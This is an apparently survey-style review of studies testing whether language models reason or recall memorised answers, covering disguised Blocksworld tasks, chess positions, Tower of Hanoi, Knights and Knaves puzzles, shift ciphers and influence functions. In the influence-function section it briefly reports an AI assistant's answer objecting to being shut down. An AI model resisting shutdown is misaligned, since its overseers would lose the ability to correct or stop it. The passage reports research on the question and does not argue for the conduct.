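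The choice of new words also matters. Kharlapenko and colleagues disguised the same puzzles in 15 ways, and QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. If the loss of familiar words were the only problem, accuracy should have been about the same under every disguise. The model did worst when the new words suggested reversible actions, such as "open" and "close", or told a coherent story, such as a court case or a year of gardening, and better when the words had little to do with one another. A low score therefore partly measures interference from the new words' everyday meanings. Such interference can stop the model from following the stated rules, but it is not evidence that the model had memorised the original puzzles.

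In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the words that describe how the blocks are arranged. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with none of these words renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed. It produced no refusals, but more of its plans contained garbled actions or actions the rules did not allow at that point.

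Replacing action names with random strings avoids misleading meanings, but it doesn't prevent a model from recalling the original task. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tried this, QwQ-32B recognised Blocksworld and mapped the strings back to the usual actions. It wrote about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other disguises. The researchers infer that the model's training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld.

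### Disguised planning tasks and the newest models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a larger test of this kind. They generated 360 new tasks from eight planning puzzles, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, and replaced every name with a random string. A program checked each plan. The models had no tools, and these are the numbers of tasks solved:

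| Solver | Ordinary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planning program) | 234 | 234 |

The conventional planner does not use the meanings of names, so the disguise has no effect on it. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks could be due to chance, but GPT-5's loss of 53 is too large for that. On the Blocksworld tasks alone, the number solved fell from 34 to 31 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 19 to 3 for DeepSeek-R1.

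In its chain of thought, Gemini often recognised four of the eight puzzles from their structure, including Blocksworld, which could have let it use a remembered strategy. It never identified the other four. But it solved seven fewer tasks in each group when random strings replaced ordinary words, falling from 104 to 97 on the puzzles it often recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others. Recognising a puzzle therefore does not seem to explain why its score fell so little. Gemini may still have used general planning routines that it learned from similar puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues note that in Blocksworld it often followed the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table first.

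Results on the original Mystery Blocksworld vary widely between recent models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu et al., 2025) reports 97.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 33.3% for GPT-5.4, over three runs of 50 problems, with another language model grading the answers. The disguised wording may not explain GPT-5.4's low score, because the model also scored only 21.3% and 49.3% on two planning tasks with ordinary words. Isolating the effect of the disguise requires comparing scores on the same puzzles in disguised and plain words.

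### Chess positions with less and less prior play

Chess makes it possible to change how familiar a question is while the rules stay exactly the same. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, assembled three sets of 500 positions:

- familiar openings, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games;
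- positions that arise after ten random moves by each side and don't occur in the database;
- random placements of the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side, most of which would never arise in a real game.

Each model had to recommend a move. The researchers used a chess engine to measure how much the move worsened the player's position, and they counted illegal moves. These are the shares of illegal moves at the models' lowest reasoning settings:

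| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar openings | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Random placement | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The GPT models followed the same pattern. With randomly placed pieces, at least 70% of their moves were illegal when the models used little or no reasoning, and their legal moves were no better than legal moves picked at random.

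Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence, because a player who has learned the rules should be able to apply them in any position. But the rules may be harder to apply in some positions than in others. In one of the random placements they publish, White's king is in check, which rules out most moves that would normally be legal. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 both gave moves that left the king in check. Checks are rare in the first few moves of a game, when a stock developing move is nearly always legal. The study has no human players for comparison. Pleiss and colleagues suggest a better control, which would use rare positions that could arise in play, with the same pieces and the same number of legal moves as the familiar ones.

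Claude's result also has a technical flaw, because 40% of its answers on the random placements hit the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens. Without those answers, its share of illegal moves is 54.3%, still far above its 2.2% on openings.

GPT-5 played better with more reasoning in every kind of position. The engine measures losses in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and an illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000. With moderate instead of minimal reasoning, GPT-5's average loss per move fell from about 51 to 12 centipawns in familiar openings and from about 846 to 299 in random placements. The difference between the two shrank from about 795 centipawns to 287, while the ratio grew from 16 to 25. Pleiss and colleagues stress the ratio and suggest that chains of thought mainly amplify memorisation. But the ratio grew because the loss in openings was already close to zero, so these figures only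 weakly support that conclusion.

### Real documents with fictitious facts

A model that answers questions about a document may draw on facts about the subject memorised in training. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing the names, dates and numbers, using rules to keep each version consistent. For example, if a text mentions 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up.

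The fictitious documents change the answers to some reasoning questions but not others. Where the answer changed, all nine models did significantly worse with the fictitious versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Where it stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse, and results ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. The documents were just as unfamiliar in both cases, so unfamiliar text alone can't account for most of the drop on questions whose answers changed.

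The old-answer rate, the share of errors that repeat the original answer, was only 1.0% to 3.2% for each model on the reasoning questions whose answers changed. This is little evidence that the models recalled the real answers instead of reading the document, and some of the matches could be accidental.

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that models rarely recall an answer instead of reasoning. Their figures rule out frequent recall on the fictitious documents, but not on the real ones. A model may answer a question about the Apollo programme from memory, or use memory to correct a mistake, and then have nothing to recall when the programme has an invented name. Its score would fall even if it never gave the original answer.

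The drop may also have little to do with reasoning. On questions where the model only has to find the answer in the text, scores fell by an average of 5.5 points across the nine models when the answers changed. The average drop on the reasoning questions was only slightly larger, at 7.2 points. Models may find it harder to pick out or reproduce invented names and dates, or a few of the generated questions may be faulty, although people reviewed the templates and the invented names.

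Longer chains of thought did not close the gap. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 3.1 points lower on the fictitious versions at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 points lower at its highest. The increase from 3.1 to 4.4 points could be due to chance.

Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and numbers in each document. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half, then partly recovered as that share approached 100%. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, accuracy should have kept falling. A half-changed document still contains names that the model associates with real facts, and some of those facts now contradict the text.

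## Generated puzzles of adjustable size

Most of the control sets described so far start from an existing test, which a model may have seen. A program can instead generate new puzzles whenever evaluators need them, using a set of rules and a random number. Templates made from school word problems also produce new problems, but with many symbolic puzzles evaluators can also increase the size without changing the rules. A second program can check the answer, move by move if necessary.

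The Tower of Hanoi is a well-known example. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver must first move the n − 1 disks above it, and afterwards move them back on top of it. The number of moves therefore roughly doubles with each disk:

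M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Ten disks need 1,023 moves. A model that has stored the solutions for up to five disks should solve those puzzles and fail at six. A model that follows a general procedure should fail more gradually, as longer solutions give it more chances to slip. If it makes each move correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it solves the whole puzzle with probability p raised to the number of moves:

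| Disks | Moves | Solved if p = 99% | Solved if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% |

In the Tower of Hanoi, a success rate that declines gradually as the number of moves grows can appear to drop suddenly when plotted against the number of disks. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves most five-disk puzzles but few eight-disk ones, even though it uses the same method for both. A sudden drop is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless it occurs at the size where the training examples are known to end.

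### Multiplication as a graph of steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) controlled the size of their problems. They represented each calculation as a computation graph, where each intermediate value is a point with arrows connecting it to the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the graph starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the last digit of the answer is 3 and the 6 is carried. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, and adding the 6 gives 34, so the answer is 343. The problem's depth is the length of the longest chain of steps from input to answer.

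"Faith and Fate" (2023) tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house with which pet, and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. As the problems grew, the models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every step. Continuing the training for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, did not help. A constant rate of slips would not explain why accuracy collapsed just beyond the training sizes. But GPT-3 had not merely stored answers either, because the new problems it solved were not in its fine-tuning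 data.

Dziri and colleagues propose that models piece together fragments of calculations they have seen. They found that the partial calculations a model wrote had appeared in the training data significantly more often when its final answer was right. Part of that difference may result from how the comparison was made, because a wrong step such as 7 × 9 = 64 can't match any correct training example, and neither can anything calculated from it.

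GPT-3's fine-tuning left out problems that multiply a four-digit number by a two-digit one. When it answered such problems correctly, 82.3% of its solutions still contained at least one error in the written steps, so those steps can't fully explain how it got the answers. The researchers suggest that many of the products appeared in its pretraining data, although it could also have calculated them in some way it did not write down.

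The study adds a theoretical argument. Suppose a model makes an error with probability ε at each step, and returns to the correct value by accident with probability at most c. Its chance sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c,

so the upper limit falls exponentially towards c/(c + ε). This applies to any solver that makes errors at such a rate, including a person who understands multiplication, so it concerns reliability and not memorisation.

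### Knights and Knaves

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combines generated puzzles with small edits. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Ella says, "Max is a knave," and Max says, "We are both knights." If Ella were a knave, her statement would be false, so Max would be a knight. His statement would then be true, making Ella a knight, which is a contradiction. Ella is therefore a knight and Max is a knave.

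Changing Max's statement to "At least one of us is a knave" reverses both answers. If Ella were a knight, Max would be a knave telling the truth, which is impossible, so Ella is the knave and Max is the knight. The method of solving the puzzle stays the same, and it is about as hard. Xie and colleagues' program makes such edits automatically and computes the new solution.

Their memorisation score is

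M = Acc × (1 − CR),

where Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves and CR is the share of those that it still solves after the edit. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and 60 of the 90 after the edit, M is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30. A model that solves nothing has a score of zero, as does a perfect reasoner, so the score means little without the accuracy.

Unreliable reasoning also raises the score. A model with a 70% chance of solving each puzzle, original or edited, independently of the others, would have an M of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 without remembering anything. If the edited puzzles are as hard as the originals, a model that solves each with probability p would have an M of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25, so unreliability alone can't explain a score above that.

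The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, mostly on 1,000 puzzles of each size from three to eight people. Scores on the eight-person training puzzles reached about 0.5, which is strong evidence of memorisation. Scores on unseen puzzles were generally lower.

Yet the models also got better at unseen puzzles as they memorised more, and training on puzzles with one number of people usually helped on puzzles with other numbers. As training went on, Llama failed the edited versions of a smaller share of the training puzzles it had solved, even though M rose. M can rise while this share falls because the model solves more puzzles overall. If Acc rises from 0.40 to 0.95 and the share falls from 0.7 to 0.5, M still rises from 0.28 to about 0.48.

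After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. Memorising the training puzzles can't account for this improvement, since about 10²⁴ such puzzles exist, and random guessing would get all eight people right only once in 256 attempts. Llama improved even when every training answer was wrong about at least one person, perhaps because most of these answers were still right about others. Learning the answer format could also explain part of Llama's gain. GPT-4o-mini, however, improved only when some of its training answers were fully correct.

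The score M can mislead when an edit changes the rules. Llama's M reached about 0.8 when the researchers redefined knights as liars, because the model solved almost none of the edited puzzles. A model that overlooks the new definition would fail these puzzles whether it had memorised the originals or solved them by reasoning.

Without fine-tuning, the best ordinary models of 2024 solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person ones. The reasoning model o1 solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles and 67% of the 18-person ones.

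### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, a study from Apple, mentioned in the opening section, made such puzzles the subject of a public dispute. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) works out how quickly the solutions grow:

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the solution |
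|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat | No single formula; 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into given stacks | Roughly proportional to n |

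In River Crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The team gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, V3.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped at medium sizes, but at larger sizes every model's accuracy collapsed to about zero. The chains of thought grew longer with puzzle size until shortly before the collapse and then shortened, even though the models had tokens left. Giving models the solution algorithm did not help with the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, which surprised the researchers because following a procedure should be easier than finding one. They concluded that the models lack a general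 ability to solve such problems.

Claude was almost perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, typically after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that training data may explain the difference, because river crossings with several pairs are rarer online. But River Crossing may simply be harder despite its shorter solution, because it requires a search among many possible boatloads, whereas a simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi.

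### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, makes three main objections. The most damaging concerns River Crossing, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. The study had marked models wrong for not solving these versions.

Lawsen also argued that the models were reaching their output limits. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, or perhaps 13. Most models failed before nine disks, where listing the moves takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen's corrected version acknowledges this and argues instead that models choose to stop early. In one published output, a model wrote that the pattern continued and it would stop there to avoid excessive length. Scoring such an answer as a failure of reasoning is unfair,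 but a few examples don't show how often this happened.

Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded. The models didn't have to write out 32,767 moves, but this is also a much weaker test of reasoning. The program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could write from memory, and it is no longer for 15 disks than for three.

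Shojaee and colleagues accepted some of the criticism. Their revised paper leaves out River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They point out that models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable. They add that models made their first wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi long before reaching any output limit. With eight disks, it came at about move 40 of 255.

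Claude's error rate per move seems to increase with the number of disks. An early mistake could still come from a constant chance of error on each move, since a rate of 2.5% would put the first mistake at move 40 on average. But at that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, and Claude almost always completed them. Claude also failed before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with ten.

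The team also tested whether random token sampling caused the collapse. With normal sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks. When it always chose the most probable token, it solved no eight-disk puzzles. This rules out unlucky sampling as the cause, but not calculation errors, which a model can make without any randomness.

### Replications with shorter answers

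Later experiments confirmed parts of both sides' arguments. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi, and none of their answers was cut off. It therefore concludes that token limits were not the main problem.

 

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reduced the output further by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. In ten trials per puzzle size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rule.

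On solvable river crossings, the same model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three. Size is a poor measure of difficulty here because a four-person boat allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the process repeats. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings but hardly any search. With five pairs and a three-person boat, few sequences work and the model has to find one.

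Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tried to separate finding a solution from carrying it out. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 an explicit algorithm for ten disks, shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and asked for the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. They attribute this to small errors in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. When the accumulated error crosses a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy is

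a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where γ is the incomplete gamma function, Γ is the ordinary gamma function, r is a noise rate and q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong. For q = 2 it simplifies to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. Accuracy stays almost flat at first and then drops, even though the model's method does not change.

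The formula fitted most of the results on eight tasks, including the multiplication and list problems from *Faith and Fate*. It has two adjustable numbers for each model and prompt, so a good fit is only moderate evidence for the proposed cause. But the formula can fail, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It did fit when the instructions made the model follow one fixed procedure, so the researchers suspect that Pro had been using different methods for different lengths. That would be closer to a collection of routines than to a single general one.

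They also found that writing numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place value, made Flash more accurate at multiplication than Pro was with the usual instructions. This suggests that keeping track of digits was a large part of the difficulty.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how far better bookkeeping can go. Their system completed a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves, the length for 20 disks, by using a separate model call for each move. For every move, it sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

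1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 99% and k = 4, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is about 99%, but without voting it would be practically zero. Small models without extended reasoning were sufficient. Because the researchers had divided the task into single steps beforehand, the result shows that the models can execute a plan reliably, but not that they can devise one.

The sizes at which models fail also keep changing. In Apple's 2025 Blocks World tests, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at about 30 blocks. In Corrêa and colleagues' larger test, described in the previous section, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 Blocksworld tasks from a set that went up to 477 blocks. The instructions differed, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but the earlier collapse was evidently not a fixed limit of language models.

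### BeyondBench

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, extended the approach to 44 tasks and tested 101 models. The 29 easy tasks include sorting and arithmetic, the five medium ones involve number sequences, and the ten hard ones include Sudoku, logic grids and the Tower of Hanoi. The medium and hard tasks come in 117 variations. Solver programs check that each puzzle has a solution and accept any valid answer, and the evaluation leaves out puzzles whose solutions would exceed a model's output limit. These precautions address two of the objections to Apple's study.

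The hard tasks produced these scores:

| Model | Without tools | With all tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 61.2% |

Gemini scored 56.2% on the main leaderboard, close to its score with code execution alone. Among open models, GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.4% and Llama-3.3-70B 27.2%. Tools let GPT-5-nano nearly match GPT-5, probably because a program can run a standard algorithm without making mistakes. With tools, the test therefore mainly measures whether a model can choose and write the right algorithm.

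Srivastava and colleagues report that accuracy dropped sharply as some puzzles grew. Models that solved 80 to 90% of 4×4 Sudokus solved fewer than 10% of 9×9 ones, and most open models failed the Tower of Hanoi with six or more disks. But a 9×9 grid has about five times as many cells as a 4×4 grid, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so accumulating errors could also explain these drops. On puzzles where the solver replaces letters with digits, GPT-OSS's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer, possibly because longer words provide more constraints.

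The researchers also argue that older benchmarks overstate reasoning, because models that score above 90% on GSM8K score only about 50% on generated tasks. This comparison is severely confounded by difficulty, since the benchmark's hard puzzles are not equivalent to school arithmetic.

### New instances of familiar puzzles

BeyondBench's protection against leaks depends on the number of possible puzzles, which the study puts at more than 10¹⁵ per task. That count includes the random numbers used to generate the puzzles, and different random numbers can produce the same puzzle. Puzzles with different texts may also have the same solution. For example, labelling three pegs with letters of the alphabet gives 15,600 versions of one Tower of Hanoi puzzle, all solved by the same moves. There are also few distinct puzzles at small sizes, and Xie and colleagues could supply only 200 training puzzles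 involving two people.

The main problem is that the puzzle types and their algorithms are well known, and generating more puzzles would not solve it. Srivastava and colleagues claim to protect only against memorising exact instances, and they count it as a success if a model learns a general strategy from similar problems. That is reasonable if the strategy works at every size, but a model can also learn a routine that works only for common sizes or layouts.

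In their own training experiment, they fine-tuned five models on 66,000 generated puzzles. Scores on puzzles outside the training set rose by 27 to 38% on the easy and medium tasks and by 10 to 15% on the hard ones. A developer could therefore raise a model's score considerably by training on puzzles from the same public generator, and a search for leaked test questions would find none.

Long solutions create a different problem, because a model that makes one mistake in hundreds of moves scores the same as one that cannot begin. Evaluators could separate the two by giving the model the correct position before each move and scoring only that move. A model that does well on single moves but fails the full puzzle has trouble carrying out a long sequence of moves. One that chooses badly even from a correct position either has not learned the procedure or can't apply it there. A high score on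 single moves would still not show whether the model had worked out the procedure or learned it from one of the many published solutions. Testing that would require puzzles with new rules, for which no one has published an algorithm.

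## Whether accuracy follows what is common in the training data

Even a well-known puzzle has versions that rarely appear in print. A general procedure, such as column multiplication, works the same way on any pair of numbers, so a model that follows one should do as well on rare inputs as on common ones of equal difficulty. A model that relies on remembered examples should do worse on the rare inputs. Researchers can test this by counting how often words and numbers occur in the training text, or by starting from a model's answer and looking for the documents that contributed to it.

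### Counting numbers in the training text

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted the whole numbers in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text. They then tested three open models trained on it, the largest of which was GPT-J, with six billion parameters. The models multiplied numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. For each model, the researchers calculated a performance gap:

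Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of first numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

With two solved examples in the input, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the numbers most frequent in the training data than on the least frequent. Its accuracy on the least frequent numbers was therefore at most 22.4%. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points.

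Difficulty is a serious confound here, because common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. Comparing numbers of similar size reduces this problem, and GPT-J's accuracy still differed by more than 20 points between problems involving 23 and those involving 24.

Converting decades to years is a better control, because every number only needs a zero added. With two examples, GPT-J got 76.5% of these conversions right, and the accuracy gap between numbers that often appear near the word "decade" and those that rarely do was 38.8 points. Difficulty can't easily explain that gap, but each group contained only about ten numbers. With eight examples, accuracy rose to 99.6% and the gap disappeared. GPT-J may have learned the rule from the examples, but accuracy that high leaves almost no room for a gap whether or not it did.

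Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency caused the errors. They suggest that equal accuracy on common and rare numbers may be necessary for a claim of reasoning, but is probably not sufficient. Even if a model is more accurate on common numbers when the sums are equally difficult, that doesn't establish that it recalled particular sums, because more training on a number could also make a general procedure more reliable on it.

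### Common and rare ciphers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, compared common and rare versions of whole tasks. Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter k places along the alphabet and continues from A after Z. If A is 1 and Z is 26, the rule for decoding is

original letter = coded letter − k, plus 26 if the result is below 1.

With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy". Decoding it means subtracting 13 from each letter's position in the alphabet and adding 26 if the result is below 1, so b (2) becomes o (15), j (10) becomes w (23) and y (25) becomes l (12). With a shift of 2, "owl" becomes "qyn", and decoding it only requires counting back two letters each time.

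A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 13, but it is about 60 times rarer in web text, partly because people on internet forums use the shift of 13 to hide spoilers. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on this and other pairs of tasks, using the version from June 2023:

| Task | Common version | Rare version | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 13 | Shift of 2 | 51% | 2% |
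| Form an acronym | From first letters | From second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Convert a number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | Reverse alphabetical order | 80% | 32% |

GPT-4 also scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3. It is hard to think of a measure of difficulty by which a shift of 2 would be much harder than both. The common number conversion is from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web pages contain many pairs of matching temperatures that a model could memorise.

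Sorting words in reverse alphabetical order may be harder in itself, since people learn the alphabet forwards. To test whether reversing an order causes difficulty, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 sort numbers in ascending and descending order, which web text mentions about equally often. It scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

Frequency does not predict the scores perfectly. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, the public collection of web text that the researchers searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, which may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does.

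As with base-9 addition, a low score on the rare version doesn't mean the model can't do the task. The instructions mostly asked for an answer without written steps. McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for these models than common ones.

### Likely and unlikely answers

The same cipher can also have a likely or an unlikely answer. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13% of sentences made of unlikely words in a scrambled order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

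P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right is how well a possible answer fits the coded text, and the second is how likely that answer is as a piece of English. In an exact cipher only one answer fits, so the second factor should matter only if the model is at least slightly unsure of its decoding. Suppose that "bjy" fits "owl" 100 times better than it fits "own", but that "own" is 10,000 times more likely after the words "a bridge of their". The product is then 100 times larger for "own". GPT-4 made this mistake, writing "own" when the coded sentence ended in "owl".

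Such errors are weak evidence of memorisation, because GPT-4 must have decoded most of the sentence to make them, and a person reading bad handwriting would also tend to see "own". But with a rarer shift, 10, its answers differed from the correct sentences by an average of 68 single-character edits, compared with about three for a shift of 13. Some of these answers were famous lines unrelated to the input, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. In those cases the model had no working procedure, at least when it answered immediately.

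### The retest on o1

A year later the same team tested a reasoning model, o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning …* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It did about as well on the rare versions of five tasks as on the common ones. Because many of its scores were close to 100%, the team made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted them better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded text shifted by 12 letters as well as text shifted by 13 when the answer was a likely sentence, but less well when the answer was unlikely. The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect on accuracy, which ranged from 47% to 92% on the cipher task.

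o1 formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, but it used far more tokens in its hidden chain of thought, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed. It evidently had a procedure that worked for both versions but took more work to apply to the unfamiliar one. OpenAI has not disclosed what o1 was trained on, so the improvement over GPT-4 could come from better general procedures or from practice on tasks like these.

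Instructions can also narrow the accuracy gap between common and rare shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) generated task instructions that describe a strategy. These helped models more with rare shifts than with common ones, possibly because they explain how to continue past the end of the alphabet. If so, the models could already follow the procedure but did not always do so unprompted. The benchmark in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) combines different shifts with both real and nonsense words, so researchers can measure the effects of a rare task and an unlikely answer separately.

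### Estimating the influence of one document

Frequency counts don't connect an answer to any particular document. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate how a model's output would change if one training document counted slightly more. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence of a document z on an output measure f, such as the log-probability of an answer, is

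I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and L(z, θ) is the model's prediction error on the document. The gradient ∇L measures how that error changes as each weight changes, and ∇f measures the same for the output. The Hessian matrix H measures how sharply the error on the whole training set curves in each direction, and so how much a change in the weights would raise the error on the rest of the data.

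In a model with a single weight, the gradients and the curvature are ordinary numbers. Suppose raising the weight lowers the error on the document (∇L = −2) and makes the answer more probable (∇f = 3), and the curvature H is 4. The influence is then −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. With N training documents, adding another copy of this one would raise the answer's log-probability by about 1.5/N.

For models with billions of parameters, the influence of a training passage on an output can only be approximated, because the exact calculation is too large. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs don't come from memorising a handful of them. They also examined an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared phrases with the answer. For the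 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene with a computer that doesn't want its crew to leave.

### Answers for facts, methods for calculations

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to compare recall with reasoning. They studied two of the company Cohere's Command R models, with seven and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic or slopes for the smaller model, and slopes or linear equations for the larger. For every question, the researchers ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's full response, including its written steps. They then looked for the answer in the top 500:

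| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

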